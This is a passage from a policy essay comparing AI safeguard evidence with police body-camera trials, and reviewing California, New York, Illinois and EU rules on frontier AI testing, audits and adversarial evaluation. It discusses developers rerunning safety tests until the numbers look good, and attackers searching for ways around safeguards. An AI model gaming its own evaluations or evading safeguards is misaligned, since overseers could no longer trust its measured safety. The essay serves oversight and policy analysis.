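Police departments bought cameras before anyone had repeated the Rialto trial, and AI developers move even faster. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets a developer publish its summary of a model's risks at the same time as it releases the model. Outsiders may then see the first evidence for a safeguard on the day users start to depend on it. By contrast, Rialto's results were public for about eighteen months before the killing in Ferguson made adopting cameras urgent.

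### Where it fails

Repeating an AI safety test is much quicker and cheaper than repeating a police trial, at least for people with access to the model. A police department had a reasonable excuse for not having repeated the Rialto trial by 2014, but an AI developer that refuses access to its model gives up an easy way to make its result more credible.

But because AI safety tests are easy to rerun, a developer can adjust one until the number looks good, even without meaning to mislead anyone. This is harder with body cameras, because a police chief can't run a trial twenty times and publish the best one.

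AI results also go out of date faster. The cameras that Washington tested in 2015 did much the same job as Rialto's in 2012, but AI companies replace their models within months. The lasting evidence is therefore about the safeguard method, and it builds up only if developers repeat the same test of that kind of safeguard on each new model. Those results would also provide an estimate of τ.

People search for ways around AI safeguards, while no large community searches for ways to defeat police cameras. The bell curve in the calculation gives good and bad surprises equal probability, but bad surprises are more likely for a safeguard against determined attackers, and they become more likely still as attackers learn.

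A large early effect is more plausible for an AI safeguard than for body cameras. Cameras influence people who have many other reasons to act as they do, so a halving of force was surprising in itself and deserved a large discount. Software can sometimes block a whole class of requests, so a fall of 90% is no reason to suspect a mistake. A reader who automatically cut every such figure to 12% would reject good safeguards.

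### Using a measure or relying on it

Discounting a result too much also has drawbacks. According to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in a California State Assembly bill analysis, early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce a risk at all.

The dilemma is less severe for many individual safeguards, because adding a safeguard takes much less evidence than relying on it. A company that adds a filter and changes nothing else loses little if the filter fails. But if the company drops another safeguard or releases a more dangerous model because of the filter, a failure leaves people unprotected.

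Suppose a chatbot with no safeguards would give 1,000 harmful answers a month. The company checks who its users are, which reduces the number to 200. These checks are expensive, and the company now has the filter from the earlier example. Adding the filter to the checks helps if the filter's true ratio is below 1. Replacing the checks with the filter protects the public better only if the ratio is below 0.2.

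Taken at face value, the test shows that adding the filter helps and that the filter could replace the checks, since the measured ratio is 0.1 and the upper end of its interval is 0.12. But if τ is 1, there is about an 82% chance that adding the filter helps and only about a 35% chance that the filter alone would do better than the checks. In that case, the evidence is good enough to justify adding the filter but clearly too weak to justify replacing the checks with it.

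The 82% is probably too low for a filter, which can make answers worse in only a few ways. It may be about right for a new training method. A measure can be said to have few drawbacks only if someone has looked for side effects like those that retesters found in TAR.

The new safeguard also has to remain an addition to the older ones. Once a company has a filter that it believes stops 90% of harmful answers, cutting staff who review suspicious accounts becomes easier, even if nobody decides to rely on the filter. Writing down in advance what would justify removing an older safeguard makes this less likely.

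The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps developers of the most advanced models comply with EU law, contains a version of this distinction. Developers who sign it agree to test their safety measures more broadly and deeply the more they rely on those measures to judge a model's risk acceptable. They also agree to test the measures under attack and to consider how likely they are to become less effective.

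Weak evidence is also a reason to introduce a measure in a way that produces better evidence, as Washington did with its cameras. An AI developer could switch on a new filter for a random half of its users first and compare the two groups. Leaving half the users unfiltered would be hard to defend for the most dangerous requests, but for spam, scams or bad medical advice, the risk would often be worth taking to learn how well the filter works in real use.

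### What the remedies can fix

Publishing a plan in advance should help even more in AI than in police trials, because developers can choose among many benchmarks, graders and ways of wording a request. But a plan is also easier to get around in AI, because a developer can run the test privately, see the result and then publish a plan to run it again. The plan is more convincing if outsiders write the prompts, or if it covers a model that the developer hasn't finished training, but even then it isn't evidence that the result will transfer.

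If developers share their code and give access to the model, outsiders can vary the conditions and test more directly whether a result transfers. The European code of practice asks that evaluations be reproducible, but its definition is loose enough that a developer can meet it without anyone repeating the test. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may show reproducibility through a successful repeat by independent researchers, by giving regulators enough data and code, or by using public tools.

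Developers who follow the code also give regulators at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and regulators can ask for more. Five samples show what a test looked like, which is useful when a benchmark's name doesn't make clear what it measures, but they are far too few to check a rate. If one answer in ten had the wrong score, five random samples would contain no wrong scores 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

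Outside testers can choose conditions that the developer did not think of or preferred to avoid. To measure what a safeguard does, they need the model both with and without it. Under the European code, developers should give some independent evaluators free access to both the version with the fewest safety measures and the strongest version on the market. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

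The code also calls for outside evaluation before release and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. METR had 10 business days for its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1. Longer evaluations let testers design their own methods and fix mistakes, but they take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This second exception depends on a conclusion about one model holding for the next. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must have no known difference likely to raise the risk, so a new flagship model would seldom qualify.

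An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, followed its own rules and described the results accurately. This protects readers against neglect and dishonesty, but an honest result can still be wrong. For example, an auditor would have found little to object to in the Rialto trial.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

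None of the three laws sets a test that a safety measure must pass. In California, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" a list of subjects, including applying safeguards, reviewing whether they are adequate and using outsiders to assess how well they work. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce risk.

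A company must follow its own framework, however, so a promise to test a safeguard becomes binding once the company publishes it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because detailed ones carry more legal risk. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reduces the problem somewhat by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

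The Governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), which describes it as including a testing requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower than that description suggests. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, not whether their safeguards work. The law firm Akerman compares this to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it.

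The Illinois audit is a fairly strong check on compliance. The auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company or receive payment that depends on the findings. METR's reviewers had similar access to non-public evidence only because Anthropic agreed to it. The company must publish the audit report, but it can first remove trade secrets and material that affects security or public safety. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so the auditor may know more than the government does.

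An audit could still lead indirectly to better evidence. If a company's framework promises that outsiders will test each major safeguard before release, the auditor can report if they didn't. If the framework promises only to "consider" outside testing, there is little to audit. In both Illinois and New York, a company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that the main duties cover, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

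All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would probably protect a company that honestly reports a 90% fall, even if the result later fails to hold in other settings. A company that called a safeguard "proven" after a single test of its own, as TASER did with cameras, might find it harder to argue that the claim was reasonable.

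Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have drafted a bill that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

EU law comes closer to requiring evidence that safeguards work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These evaluations are meant to identify and reduce serious risks. The duty has applied since August 2025. It covers testing the model but doesn't specify how to measure the effect of each safeguard.

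The code of practice supplies that detail, but it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

| Law | When the main duties start | Does it require testing a measure's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Already in force | No set test, but a company must follow its published framework |
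| New York | January 2027 | No set test, but the framework must be detailed and the company must follow it |
| Illinois | January 2028 | No set test, but an auditor checks compliance every year |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | Requires adversarial testing of the model |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | On signing | Yes, with more testing where more depends on the measure |

The European rules depend on regulators who can judge the evidence they receive. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They still wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow frontier AI developments.

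Under the code, developers deciding whether a risk is acceptable must leave a safety margin that allows for safeguards failing and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The allowance for historical accuracy is similar to the discount calculated for Rialto. Body cameras now have a track record that would have justified cutting Rialto's figure by at least half. AI developers have no comparable record of how often their early results held up, so for now each company has to choose its own margin.
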